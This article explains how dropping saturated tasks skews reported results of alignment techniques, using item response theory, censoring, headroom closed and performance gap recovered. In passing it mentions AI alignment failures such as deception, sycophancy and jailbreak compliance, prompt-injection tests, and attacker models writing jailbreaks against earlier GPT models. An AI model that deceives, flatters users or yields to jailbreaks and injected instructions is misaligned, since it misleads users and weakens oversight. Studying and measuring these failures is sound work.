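# How discarding saturated tasks can bias conclusions about alignment techniques

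## Saturated tasks and item response theory

Alignment techniques are methods for making an AI model behave as its developers and users intend, such as training it further on well-judged refusals or having a second model check its answers. Researchers evaluate a technique by scoring a model on a set of tasks with and without it. Many leave out tasks on which the model without the technique already scores close to the maximum or minimum, because they think such tasks provide almost no information. Leaving these tasks out can change the size of the reported effect, how the effect varies with model size, and what researchers conclude about tasks too hard for people to check.

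Suppose a team uses ten tasks of 100 prompts each to test a training method for refusing harmful requests. Without the method, the model passes 98% of the prompts on three of the tasks and an average of 60% on the other seven. With the method, it passes 99% on the three and an average of 70% on the seven. The team drops the three tasks because the model passes them anyway, and reports an average gain of 10 percentage points. Over all ten tasks, the average gain is 7.3 points. Both averages are correct, but a reader who sees only the 10 may well apply it to prompts like those the team left out.

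A model's *baseline score* is its score on a task before the researchers apply the technique. A *task filter* is a rule that decides which tasks stay in the experiment. The team's rule might have been to drop any task with a baseline score above 95%. The three dropped tasks are *saturated*, which means that the model scores so near the maximum that further improvement can hardly show. On a *floor-level task*, the model scores so near the minimum that decline can hardly show. Saturated tasks can still show decline, and floor-level tasks can still show improvement. For example, a score of 98% can rise by only two points but fall by 98. The minimum isn't always zero, since blind guessing earns about 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options.

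There is no agreed cut-off for saturation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated if the three most capable models of the preceding half-year all answer it correctly. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are already satisfied. *The Diabetes Treatment Satisfaction Questionnaire change version (DTSQc)*, a study of diabetes treatment, counted every baseline satisfaction score of 30 or more out of 36 as "at ceiling", because patients just below the maximum have very little room to show an increase. This rule uses each patient's own starting score, as a filter on baseline scores does, whereas the benchmark rule uses other models' results.

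### Ability, difficulty and log-odds

A percentage score depends on both the test taker's ability and the test's difficulty, so 80% on a hard exam indicates more ability than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed from the 1950s onward for educational and psychological testing, separates the two. It places each test taker's ability and the difficulty of each question, or *item*, on a common scale. Statisticians estimate all these positions together from a table of who answered which item correctly. The test takers can also be language models. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a table of 1,348 models and 5,761 benchmark questions. A task in an alignment experiment may be one item or a set of them. For a set of similar items, the chance of success in the formulas below is the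 model's expected score.

The simplest version is the *Rasch model*, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The chance of success, P, depends only on the difference between the test taker's ability, θ (theta), and the item's difficulty, b:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units, and 98% at four. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, and it never reaches 0% or 100%.

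The curve's flat ends are easier to handle in *log-odds*. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, a 90% chance 9 to 1, and a 98% chance 49 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithms of these odds, which are 0, 2.20 and 3.89. In the Rasch model, the log-odds of success equal θ − b. A technique that raises a model's ability by one unit therefore raises its log-odds by one on every item, easy or hard.

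The same one-unit rise takes a score from 50% to 73% on one item, from 90% to 96% on another, and from 98% to 99.3% on a third. A drop from a high score is easier to see than a rise, since losing one unit takes 98% to 94.7%.

The *two-parameter model* adds a number for how sharply an item separates weaker from stronger test takers. This is the item's *discrimination*, a, and it multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty:

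P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a test taker's ability is one unit above an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 62% if the item's discrimination is 0.5 and 88% if it is 2. The extra parameter matters for AI data because discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within each of the eight safety benchmarks that *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analyzed with the model. For multiple-choice items, some researchers also add a guessing floor, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* sets at one divided by the number of options.

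### Information about ability

One right or wrong answer is weak evidence of ability, and how weak depends on two things. One is how fast the chance of success changes as ability changes. On the two-parameter curve that rate is a × P × (1 − P). The other is how much the answer varies by luck, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is P × (1 − P). Squaring the rate of change and dividing it by the variance gives the item's *information* about ability:

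information = a² × P × (1 − P)

The formula's value is highest at even odds, where the answer is hardest to predict, and falls toward zero for items that the test taker is almost certain to pass or fail. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate (the typical size of its error) is one divided by the square root of the total. The following values assume a discrimination of 1.

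| Chance of success | Odds | Log-odds | Chance after ability rises by one unit | Information per item | Standard error of ability from 100 such items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 | 5.3% | 0.0196 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 73.1% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 96.1% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 3.89 | 99.3% | 0.0196 | 0.71 |

An item with a 98% chance of success provides about a thirteenth as much information as an item at 50%, so a tester would need nearly 1,300 items at 98% to match the precision of 100 items at 50%. Even with twice the discrimination, an item at 98% has an information value of only 0.078, which is less than the 0.09 of an ordinary item at 90%.

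Real benchmarks contain many such items. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that a large share of items had information below 0.0001, and that this share was largest for the weakest and strongest models. At a discrimination of 1, information that low means the model's chance of success is above 99.99% or below 0.01%. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that the great majority of items on several safety benchmarks carry little information at the median model's ability.

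Which items are most informative depends on the model. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a training run in which a model's ability climbed steadily over 50 checkpoints, and calculated how informative each item in HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, was during the run. The most informative items were very easy ones at the start and very hard ones at the end. So a task is saturated for a particular model at a particular stage, and a filter based on baseline scores will keep different tasks for different models.

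The information formula gives a good statistical reason to filter out saturated tasks when the aim is to estimate ability, but measuring an average gain in percentage points is a different aim. The standard error of a percentage score is the square root of P × (1 − P) divided by the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, it is 5 points for a task at 50% and 1.4 points for a task at 98%. The small value of P × (1 − P) on a saturated task therefore makes the task a poor guide to ability but makes its percentage score more precise. An error of 1.4 points is still too large to tell 98% from 99% on one task. But in the constructed example, the three dropped tasks had small gains that the team could have measured fairly precisely, and they would have added less noise to the ten-task average than most of the tasks the team kept.

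### Capped scores, removed tasks and faulty answer keys

Statisticians call a score *censored* when the researcher knows only that the true value lies at or beyond some limit. For example, someone who could have recalled 15 words scores 12 on a 12-word memory test. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated how such caps affect before-and-after comparisons. They gave people normally distributed true scores and a medium-sized true gain, then capped the scores so that 10%, 20% or 30% of people hit the maximum on the first test. With 100 people and equal spread on both tests, the ordinary analysis underestimated the gain by about 15%, 28% and 39%, respectively. When the true scores were 50% more spread out on the second test, the underestimates were 44%, 61% and 72%.

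A cap can also create an apparent effect where none exists. In the runs with unequal spread and no true gain, the ordinary test gave a false positive 18% to 46% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. This happened because the cap cut more off the wider distribution, which lowered its mean.

Because a censored score stays in the data, an analyst can adjust for the censoring. Wang and Li used a Tobit model, which treats each capped score as "this value or higher" and calculates how likely such values are under a normal distribution. In their simulations this removed nearly all of the bias, though they had drawn the true scores from a normal distribution, as the model assumes. They also reanalysed a real test in which 96 young adults recalled a list of 12 words on two occasions. A third of them recalled all 12 words the first time, and 42% did the second time. The ordinary analysis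 estimated a gain of 0.18 words, which was not statistically significant, while the Tobit model estimated a statistically significant gain of 0.38 words.

Whether this carries over to a safety task depends on whether the cap hides higher true scores. Wang and Li assume that it does, and they set aside cases in which the maximum is the best that a person can do. Both readings are possible for a model that refuses all 100 harmful prompts. Its score is censored as a measure of its general tendency to refuse, since harder prompts might still separate it from another model with the same score, but it is exact as a measure of its refusal rate on those 100 prompts.

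*Truncation* loses more information, because the cases beyond the limit are missing from the data altogether. In the strict sense of the term, even their number is unknown. A task filter truncates the set of tasks at a chosen baseline score. If the team in the constructed example reports that it dropped three tasks with a baseline score of 98%, a reader can work out that the gains on those tasks lay between −98 and +2 points, so the ten-task average was at most 7.6. If the team does not mention the dropped tasks, the reader cannot work out these limits.

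Removing items on which every model gets the same result does no harm if the goal is to compare those models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, along with items without valid answers, which reduced their set from 5,255 safety items to 5,067. An item that all models pass cannot help to rank them. It also disrupts the fitting, because lowering its estimated difficulty always fits the data slightly better, so the estimate diverges toward minus infinity. Someone who wanted the average rate of safe answers over the whole collection would still need those items.

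A third possibility is that the last few percent are mistakes in the test. Suppose that 2 of the 100 prompts in a saturated task have the wrong answer in the key, or that an automatic grader misreads them. A model that handles every prompt correctly then scores 98%, and a technique can raise that score only by getting the model to repeat the errors in the key. Hofmann and colleagues checked for such items in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, using error annotations from an earlier project. A random draw of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 when they chose questions by their information. Mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, since greater ability does little to help a model match a wrong key. The formula squares discrimination, so these items have little information and are rarely chosen.

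That result is some evidence for selecting items by information. It gives less support to filtering by baseline score, which drops a whole task when most of its items are easy and leaves faulty items in the harder tasks. Researchers also can't tell from the score alone whether two failures in 100 prompts are harmful answers or errors in the answer key, so someone has to read them.

### What a ceiling does to rankings

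If saturated tasks provide little information about ability on the percentage scale, a different scale might help. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) tests this idea with simulated examinees. The usual ability scale has no upper or lower limit. Choi studies an alternative that runs from 0, where a person can do none of the tasks in a domain, to 1, where a person can do all of them. Choi reasoned that any advantage of such a scale would appear among strong examinees taking a test that is too easy for them.

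The simulation generated answers from the two-parameter model and kept the items fixed while the examinees' average ability rose. Choi then calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and true abilities of the top fifth of examinees. Rank correlation is 1 when the two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Average ability of examinees | Share with a perfect score | Rank correlation in the top fifth, usual scale | Rank correlation in the top fifth, bounded scale | Distinct estimates in the top fifth, usual scale |
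|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.545 | 0.537 | 369 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.375 | 0.367 | 113 |
| 3 | 24.7% | 0.276 | 0.281 | 43 |

The correlation fell equally on both scales, by about half, as perfect scores went from almost none to a quarter of the examinees. The last column shows the reason, which is that examinees who answer every item correctly have identical records that no method of analysis can rank. Choi concludes that the loss is in the data and that no choice of scale can repair it. The exact correlations would differ for a set of AI benchmarks, but the argument about identical records applies to any test taker. Dropping the saturated items does not help either, because two models that passed everything still have identical records on the remaining items. Separating them requires more data, such as answers to harder items.

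On the usual scale, a perfect score has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely. Analysts avoid this by adding an assumption about how abilities are spread in the population, which then strongly affects the estimates for perfect scorers. Choi's reanalysis of a five-item section of the Law School Admission Test, a US entrance exam, illustrates the size of this effect. Of 1,000 people, 298 had answered all five items correctly, and three standard estimation methods placed them at 0.67, 0.75 and 1.00 on the bounded scale.

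Another of Choi's simulations estimated the share of all the items in a collection that each examinee could be expected to answer correctly. For able examinees who took the whole collection and scored near the ceiling, the plain percentage score had a typical error of 0.054. The error was 0.068 for the bounded model and 0.094 for the usual model, because both pulled high scorers' estimates toward the average of an earlier, weaker group. When the examinees took only 12 easy items, the plain percentage had an error of 0.24 in estimating performance on the whole collection, against about 0.10 for either model. A percentage score near the ceiling can therefore be an accurate record of how often a test taker succeeds on the items it covers, even where it hardly separates one strong test taker from another, but a score on the easy items alone is a poor estimate for the rest.

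## Why and how researchers leave saturated tasks out

### How common saturation is

Many popular benchmarks no longer separate the strongest models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They call a benchmark saturated when its five best models score so close together that chance could explain the differences, and are near the benchmark's ceiling. Since the true ceiling is rarely known, they use the highest score any model has reached. Five models that all score about 40% can therefore produce a high saturation index, although the researchers would call that stagnation.

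The index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth model divided by the standard error of that gap. It is 1 when the models tie and close to 0 when they are far apart. Values of 0.7 or more count as high.

When calculating the standard error, the index replaces the number of questions with its square root, because a few enormous benchmarks would otherwise appear almost free of noise. In a hypothetical example, the best model scores 90% and the fifth 89% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions. The index is 0.95 with the square root, which is very high, and 0.005 with the full number, which is very low. Switching to the full number left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same one of five saturation bands, though their order from least to most saturated changed little. The switch can only lower the index, so the count of 29 out of 60 is on the high side.

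Saturation affected 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years and 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

These figures describe the strongest models, so researchers who want to train a small model need a rule based on that model's own scores.

### A filter based on the model's own scores

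Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, state such a rule and their reasons for it. They tested whether AI agents can find training methods that reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals).

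For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model, the *target model*, for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, and the agents used the results to plan their next attempts. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The program also rejected any method that clearly lowered the target model's scores on three tests of general capability.

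The authors used a filter to choose the target model for each failure. A model passed only if its baseline score was above 0.05 and below 0.9 on every safety benchmark for that failure. Each benchmark also had to have at least 25 samples that its scorer could grade. A model with baseline scores of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.92 on three benchmarks would fail, even though it has plenty of room to improve on two of them. Among the models that passed, the authors picked the one with the most room to improve. They ended up with five target models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, such as Gemma-2-2B for deception and Phi-4-mini for jailbreaks.

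The researchers left saturated tasks out mainly to imitate the real task of fixing a failure that a model actually has. They also set a lower limit on baseline scores because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks some capability the benchmark requires, which alignment training is unlikely to supply. For example, a small model might fail a test of ignoring malicious instructions in a tool's output because it can't use the tool at all.

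The minimum of 25 samples was meant to limit noise. It is lenient, since a score of 50% on 25 samples has a standard error of 10 percentage points. But the average benchmark had about 200 test examples, which lowers the standard error to 3.5 points.

The way the study combined scores gives another reason to avoid nearly saturated benchmarks. For each benchmark, the study calculated the *headroom closed*, which is the gain divided by the distance from the baseline score to a perfect score. It then took the geometric mean over the benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no gain. Suppose one benchmark has 100 prompts and a baseline score of 98%, and a method raises the model's true success rate to 99%. The trained model would still score 98% or less about a quarter of the time, and the method's overall score would then be zero however well it did on the other benchmarks.

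The methods worked beyond the benchmarks that the agents had optimized. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains from selected methods also persisted on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. On almost every failure, these methods improved behavior in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model holds conversations with another to provoke bad behavior.

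Twenty-eight experienced researchers also contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more headroom than the best human idea. The comparison favors the agents, because theirs was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

Because of the filter, the main results are about small models with a clear weakness, so they are weaker evidence about a model that already scores 0.95 on one of the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to choose benchmarks again for each model, since tasks become easier as models improve. They also warn that benchmarks are only proxies for behavior in real use. They did not test whether the gains survive further reinforcement learning, and their check on general capability could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

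In two further experiments, the authors kept the tasks with little room for improvement and changed the metric instead. Agents trained models of 32 and 72 billion parameters against ten failures at once, scored with Petri. The authors explain that the untrained models were already close to the safe end on most of the ten, so a plain geometric mean would too easily be zero. They therefore took the geometric mean over only the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share of the ten that did. This explanation fits the reported scores poorly, since the untrained 32-billion-parameter model averaged 6.2 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 10. But the metric would work the same way for failures that are near the safe end.

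### Tests built from earlier models' failures

AI companies face the same problem with each new release, when they publish safety test results in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company's recent models scored nearly perfectly on its standard test of requests for forbidden content, so the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing that test and use a harder set called Production Benchmarks, which has longer conversations that resemble real use.

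On the harder set, the fast version of GPT-5 was significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, at handling requests for illicit advice, but significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. A test on which both models score close to 100% might have shown neither difference.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) said that the company had built its current Production Benchmarks from cases its existing models did not yet handle ideally. It warned that error rates on these benchmarks "are not representative of average production traffic". For one jailbreak test, OpenAI told attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI said was to be expected given how the prompts were written.

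Choosing prompts this way makes the improvement hard to interpret. Two equally robust models with different weak spots would show the same pattern if the attackers had targeted only one of them. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that played no part in producing Astra's training data. This helps show that Astra had not merely learned to recognize the attacks in its training, but the comparison with the earlier models is still uneven.

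The same system card retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, because recent models had saturated them. Their replacements are quickly becoming saturated too. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in one and 99.99% in another.

Chen and colleagues' rule keeps a benchmark in use as long as some suitable model does badly enough on it, whereas OpenAI drops a test for all models once the newest ones have mastered it. The two approaches can therefore lead to different task sets.

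### The case for filtering

Running tests takes time and money, and a study that compares many techniques has to run them again for each one. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents proposed 1,601 methods. When the researchers moved to ten failures at once, they estimated that public benchmarks would require 30 to 50 evaluations per method, and they used a single audit instead.

Choosing items carefully can greatly reduce the cost of evaluating a model. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They fitted a version of item response theory with several abilities per model, then chose the items for each new model that would most improve its predicted scores. After 16 items, they could predict the model's average scores on 112 tasks that it had not attempted,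 with a typical error of less than 7 percentage points. An average item from a task about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run as a question about world religions. When they also took the cost of each item into account, the number of tokens needed for that accuracy fell from 141,000 to 22,000.

An error of 7 points is acceptable for a rough profile of a model but too large for most tests of a technique, where the whole gain may be 7 points or less. Researchers who have to replace the tasks they discard also need time and money to build and verify new ones, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* points out.

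Noise is a stronger reason to leave saturated tasks out. Suppose a technique raises the log-odds of success by one unit on every task, and a team scores the model on 200 prompts without the technique and 200 with it. On a task with a baseline score of 50%, the expected gain is 23 points, which is 4.9 times its standard error. On a task with a baseline of 98%, the expected gain is 1.3 points, which is 1.1 times its standard error. Scores are less noisy at 98% than at 50%, but the gain shrinks by more than the noise does. The team would need about 4,100 prompts for each measurement to detect the gain on the saturated task equally clearly.

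Errors in the answer key can account for most of the remaining failures on a saturated task. Chen and colleagues checked for them by reading about 25 examples from each benchmark. That would catch a badly flawed benchmark, but if 5% of the labels were wrong, a sample of 25 would contain no wrong label about 28% of the time. Other errors make a task look harder than it is. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions. A filter that removes tasks with high baseline scores would keep many of these flawed tasks.

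The remaining argument is that saturated items provide almost no information about ability. Hofmann and colleagues built a testing method, Fluid Benchmarking, on this idea. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 102 language models to estimate every item's difficulty and discrimination. A new language model then answers one item at a time. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item that provides the most information at that level. The final estimate is the model's score.

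They tried this on 61 to 94 training checkpoints from each of six models and compared it with two simpler methods. Both drew items at random, but one reported the percentage correct and the other converted the answers into an estimate of ability.

| Measure | Items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
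| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation between checkpoints (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Correlation of score with training progress (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Fluid Benchmarking did best on every measure, and its advantage was largest with few items. It also delayed saturation. During the last 30% of one model's training, accuracy on HellaSwag stayed roughly flat, while the ability estimate kept rising.

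These gains may not carry over to the usual task filter, which changes the set of items but then averages the percentages without adjusting for difficulty. With 500 items, random selection predicted a model's rank almost as well as Fluid Benchmarking, as long as the score accounted for item difficulty. The choice of items mainly reduced fluctuation in the scores.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested a fixed set of 1,848 harder questions from MMLU, which is closer to what a filter produces. The fixed set's error in predicting rank was 14.5, compared with 8.3 for Fluid Benchmarking with the same number of items. Fluid Benchmarking also has a limit at the hard end, because it gave the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models solved. It can't tell these items apart when a stronger model arrives, so someone has to refit it with newer models.

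### Why a Rasch analysis can ignore some items

The best mathematical argument for filtering comes from the Rasch model, in which a test taker's log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. Analysts who fit this model routinely discard items that everyone passes or everyone fails, since these have no finite difficulty estimate. According to *TopicResponse* (2016), some programs delete such items, and others adjust the counts slightly so that they can still compute an estimate.

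*Conditional estimation* shows why deleting saturated tasks need not distort the result. The method exists because estimating all abilities and difficulties together is inconsistent. As *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) explains, the number of unknowns grows with the data, so the estimates don't settle on the true values. Conditional estimation removes some of the unknowns by treating certain totals as given. Analysts usually take each person's number of correct answers as given and estimate the difficulties. Because the Rasch model treats people and items symmetrically, they can also take the number of passes on each item as given and estimate the differences in ability.

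Consider a model with and without an alignment technique, and let δ (delta) be the amount by which the technique raises its ability. Both versions attempt the same prompt, and their chances of passing are P₁ with the technique and P₀ without it. If exactly one of them passes, the odds that it is the version with the technique are:

P₁(1 − P₀) / [P₀(1 − P₁)] = e^(θ + δ − b) / e^(θ − b) = e^δ

The baseline ability θ and the difficulty b both cancel, which leaves only δ, the effect of the technique. To estimate δ, an analyst counts the prompts that only the version with the technique passes, divides by the number that only the other version passes, and takes the natural logarithm. Prompts that both versions pass add no information about δ because, given two passes on a prompt, both versions must have passed it, whatever the size of δ. The same is true of prompts that both fail.

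The following table shows the expected results for 1,000 prompts at each of three baseline scores when δ is 1.

| Baseline score | Both pass | Only with the technique | Only without it | Both fail | Ratio of the two middle columns, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 366 | 366 | 134 | 134 | 2.72 |
| 90% | 865 | 96 | 35 | 4 | 2.72 |
| 98% | 973 | 20 | 7 | 0 | 2.72 |

The ratio is the same in every row, and its logarithm is 1, the correct value of δ. A team that dropped the whole task at 98% would lose 27 useful prompts out of 1,000 and some precision, but its estimate of δ would not shift. *Assessing Learning in Small Sized Physics Courses* (2015) states more generally that, when all items have equal discrimination, it doesn't matter which of them a tester uses to estimate ability. With two test takers, as here, estimating everything together would give exactly twice the correct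 δ, however many prompts there are.

Conditional estimation discards individual prompts based on both versions' results, whereas a task filter discards whole tasks based only on the baseline score. The mathematics can still justify the filter, but only under four conditions.

### When the defense holds

The first condition is that the Rasch model fits the data. In this model, all items have the same discrimination, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discriminations varied about tenfold within safety benchmarks. When discrimination varies, a one-unit rise in ability raises the log-odds more on some items than on others, so the estimated effect depends on which items remain. The model also has only one ability. Hofmann and colleagues got better results from one ability per benchmark than from several, but Krumdick and colleagues found that several abilities predicted scores better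 across their 163 tasks. A single ability may therefore be a reasonable simplification within one benchmark but not for a varied collection of safety tests.

The technique must also shift the log-odds equally on every task. This condition failed in one experiment by Chen and colleagues, whose agents optimized a training method against only one prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. A uniform shift cannot raise the score on one task and lower it on another. Tuning to a single benchmark made this an extreme case, but it shows that tasks with the same label can respond very differently. If saturated tasks respond differently from the rest, an estimate based on the remaining tasks will be wrong for the saturated ones.

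Third, the researchers must not select tasks using the same noisy scores that they then analyze. Suppose a team kept only the prompts in the first row of the table above that the model had failed without the technique. This would remove the 134 prompts that only the untreated model passed, so the technique would appear never to do harm. Filtering whole tasks causes a milder version of this problem. With 200 prompts, a task with a true success rate of 91% will score below a 90% cut-off about a quarter of the time. If that low score also serves as the baseline, some of the later gain will be due to chance. A team can avoid this by selecting tasks on one run of the untreated model and measuring the baseline on another. OpenAI's tests are more prone to the problem, at least when the company compares a new model with the earlier models whose failures shaped the prompts.

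Finally, the question has to be about ability. In the table, the technique adds one unit of ability in every row, but the gain in percentage points is far larger in the first row than in the last. To estimate how many more safe answers its users will get, a company needs to know how often each kind of prompt occurs. If most real requests resemble the last row, an average over the harder tasks will greatly overstate the benefit.

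Chen and colleagues report their results as headroom closed, so the argument from the Rasch model would not apply to their averages even if the other three conditions held. But they filtered tasks because they wanted to study failures that a model has, and this reason doesn't depend on that argument. It is a good reason as long as readers apply the results only to models with similar failures.

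## How the choice of score sets the direction of the bias

Even when a technique works equally well on every task, a filter can raise or lower its reported effect, depending on which score researchers use. In a constructed example without noise, a model scores 98%, 85%, 50%, 15% and 2% on five tasks, and a technique adds exactly 1 to its log-odds of success on each.

| Baseline score | Score with the technique | Gain in points | Headroom closed | Change in log-odds |
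|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.3% | 1.3 | 63% | 1 |
| 85% | 93.9% | 8.9 | 59% | 1 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 46% | 1 |
| 15% | 32.4% | 17.4 | 20% | 1 |
| 2% | 5.3% | 3.3 | 3% | 1 |

Over all five tasks, the average gain is 10.8 points and the average headroom closed is 38%. Dropping the 98% task raises the average gain to 13.2 points, because that task has the smallest gain, but lowers the average headroom closed to 32%, because it has the largest share of headroom closed. The log-odds effect stays at 1.

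A filter that keeps only tasks with baselines between 5% and 90%, similar to Chen and colleagues' rule, removes the tasks at both ends. The average gain is then 16.5 points, about 50% higher than for the full set. Headroom closed averages 42%, also higher than for the full set, because the 2% task had lowered that average more than the 98% task had raised it. So a filter can bias average headroom closed in either direction, depending on how many tasks it removes at each end.

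No published alignment experiment seems to report its average effect both with and without the saturated tasks, so the size of these shifts in practice is unknown.

### Why headroom closed rises with the baseline

Let p be the baseline score and δ the amount that the technique adds to the log-odds. Adding δ to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^δ, so the new score is:

p′ = p × e^δ / (1 − p + p × e^δ)

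The failure rate falls from 1 − p to (1 − p) / (1 − p + p × e^δ). Headroom closed is the share of failures that the technique removes:

headroom closed = (p′ − p) / (1 − p) = 1 − 1 / (1 − p + p × e^δ)

When δ is positive, a higher baseline makes the last denominator larger, so headroom closed rises. It is close to zero for very low baselines and approaches 1 − e^(−δ) (63% when δ is 1) for very high ones.

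The technique divides the odds of failure by 2.7 on every task. On the 98% task, the odds of failure are 1 to 49. When failures are that rare, dividing their odds by 2.7 also divides their number by almost 2.7. On the 2% task, the odds of failure are 49 to 1, and dividing them by 2.7 leaves 18 to 1, so the model still fails 94.7% of the time.

The gain in points equals the headroom closed multiplied by 1 − p, so it is small when the baseline p is near 0% or 100%. When δ is 1, the gain peaks at 24.5 points, at a baseline of 38%.

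Some researchers use headroom closed to compare tasks with different baselines. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) asks whether training a model on its own outputs helps most where the model is weakest. The paper argues that a skill with a lower starting score will gain more points for the same effort, and it corrects for this by dividing each gain by the available headroom. Under a constant shift in log-odds, this overcorrects. A skill that starts at 50% gains more points than one that starts at 85%, but closes a smaller share of its headroom. The argument about points also fails at lower baselines, where a skill that starts at 15% gains fewer points than one that starts at 50%.

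The paper's safeguard is to compare the weak skill with another that starts about equally low. This comparison works even if the headroom-closed score depends on the baseline. If the weak skill also closed more headroom than the easy one, that would be strong evidence, because a uniform shift in log-odds would produce the opposite result.

The effect in log-odds can also vary from task to task. Suppose instead that a technique has a second model check each answer, and this fixes 40% of the failures on every task. Headroom closed is then 40% on every task, so discarding tasks doesn't change its average. But the effect in log-odds ranges from 0.5 on the 98% task to 3.5 on the 2% task, and dropping the 98% task raises the average from 1.4 to 1.7. A team can compare the effects on individual tasks to see which pattern is closer to its own data, but only if it keeps tasks with a wide range of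 baselines.

### Performance gap recovered and small denominators

Experiments on *weak-to-strong generalization* use a related ratio. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small models supervise larger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels and used its predictions to train a large model, the student. They also trained a copy of the large model directly on correct labels and called its score the *strong ceiling*. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is:

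PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (strong ceiling − supervisor's score)

It is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it matches the strong ceiling.

PGR also depends on the baseline. Suppose the supervisor scores 98%, 85%, 50%, 15% and 2% on five tasks, and on each task the student is one unit of log-odds above the supervisor and the strong ceiling is two units above. The student always covers half the distance in log-odds, but its PGRs are 73%, 70%, 61%, 42% and 29%. Dropping the 98% task lowers the average PGR from 55% to 51%.

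A tiny denominator is a bigger problem in practice. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models, which predict which of two responses people prefer. In one setting, the supervisor chose correctly on 71.05% of the test pairs and the strong ceiling was 71.31%, a gap of only 0.26 points. A student trained in the ordinary way reached 71.50%, for a PGR of 173%. Another method, SEAM, left the student at 67.63%, for a PGR of −1,315%. With different models and data, where the gap was 5.31 points, ordinary training gained 1.71 points, nearly four times as much as in the first setting, but the PGR was only 32%.

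The gap of 0.26 points could easily be due to chance. Across three training runs, the standard deviation was 0.65 points for the supervisor and 0.72 for the strong ceiling, so the gap has a standard error of about 0.56 points. If the strong ceiling had scored 0.56 points lower, the same student would have had a PGR of −150%. In another setting, the published figures imply a gap of about 0.08 points, or roughly one of the 1,222 test pairs, so a gain of 1.23 points became a PGR of 1,537.5%. Le and colleagues warn that PGR can take extreme values when the gap is small. They include it for comparison with earlier work and also report gains in points.

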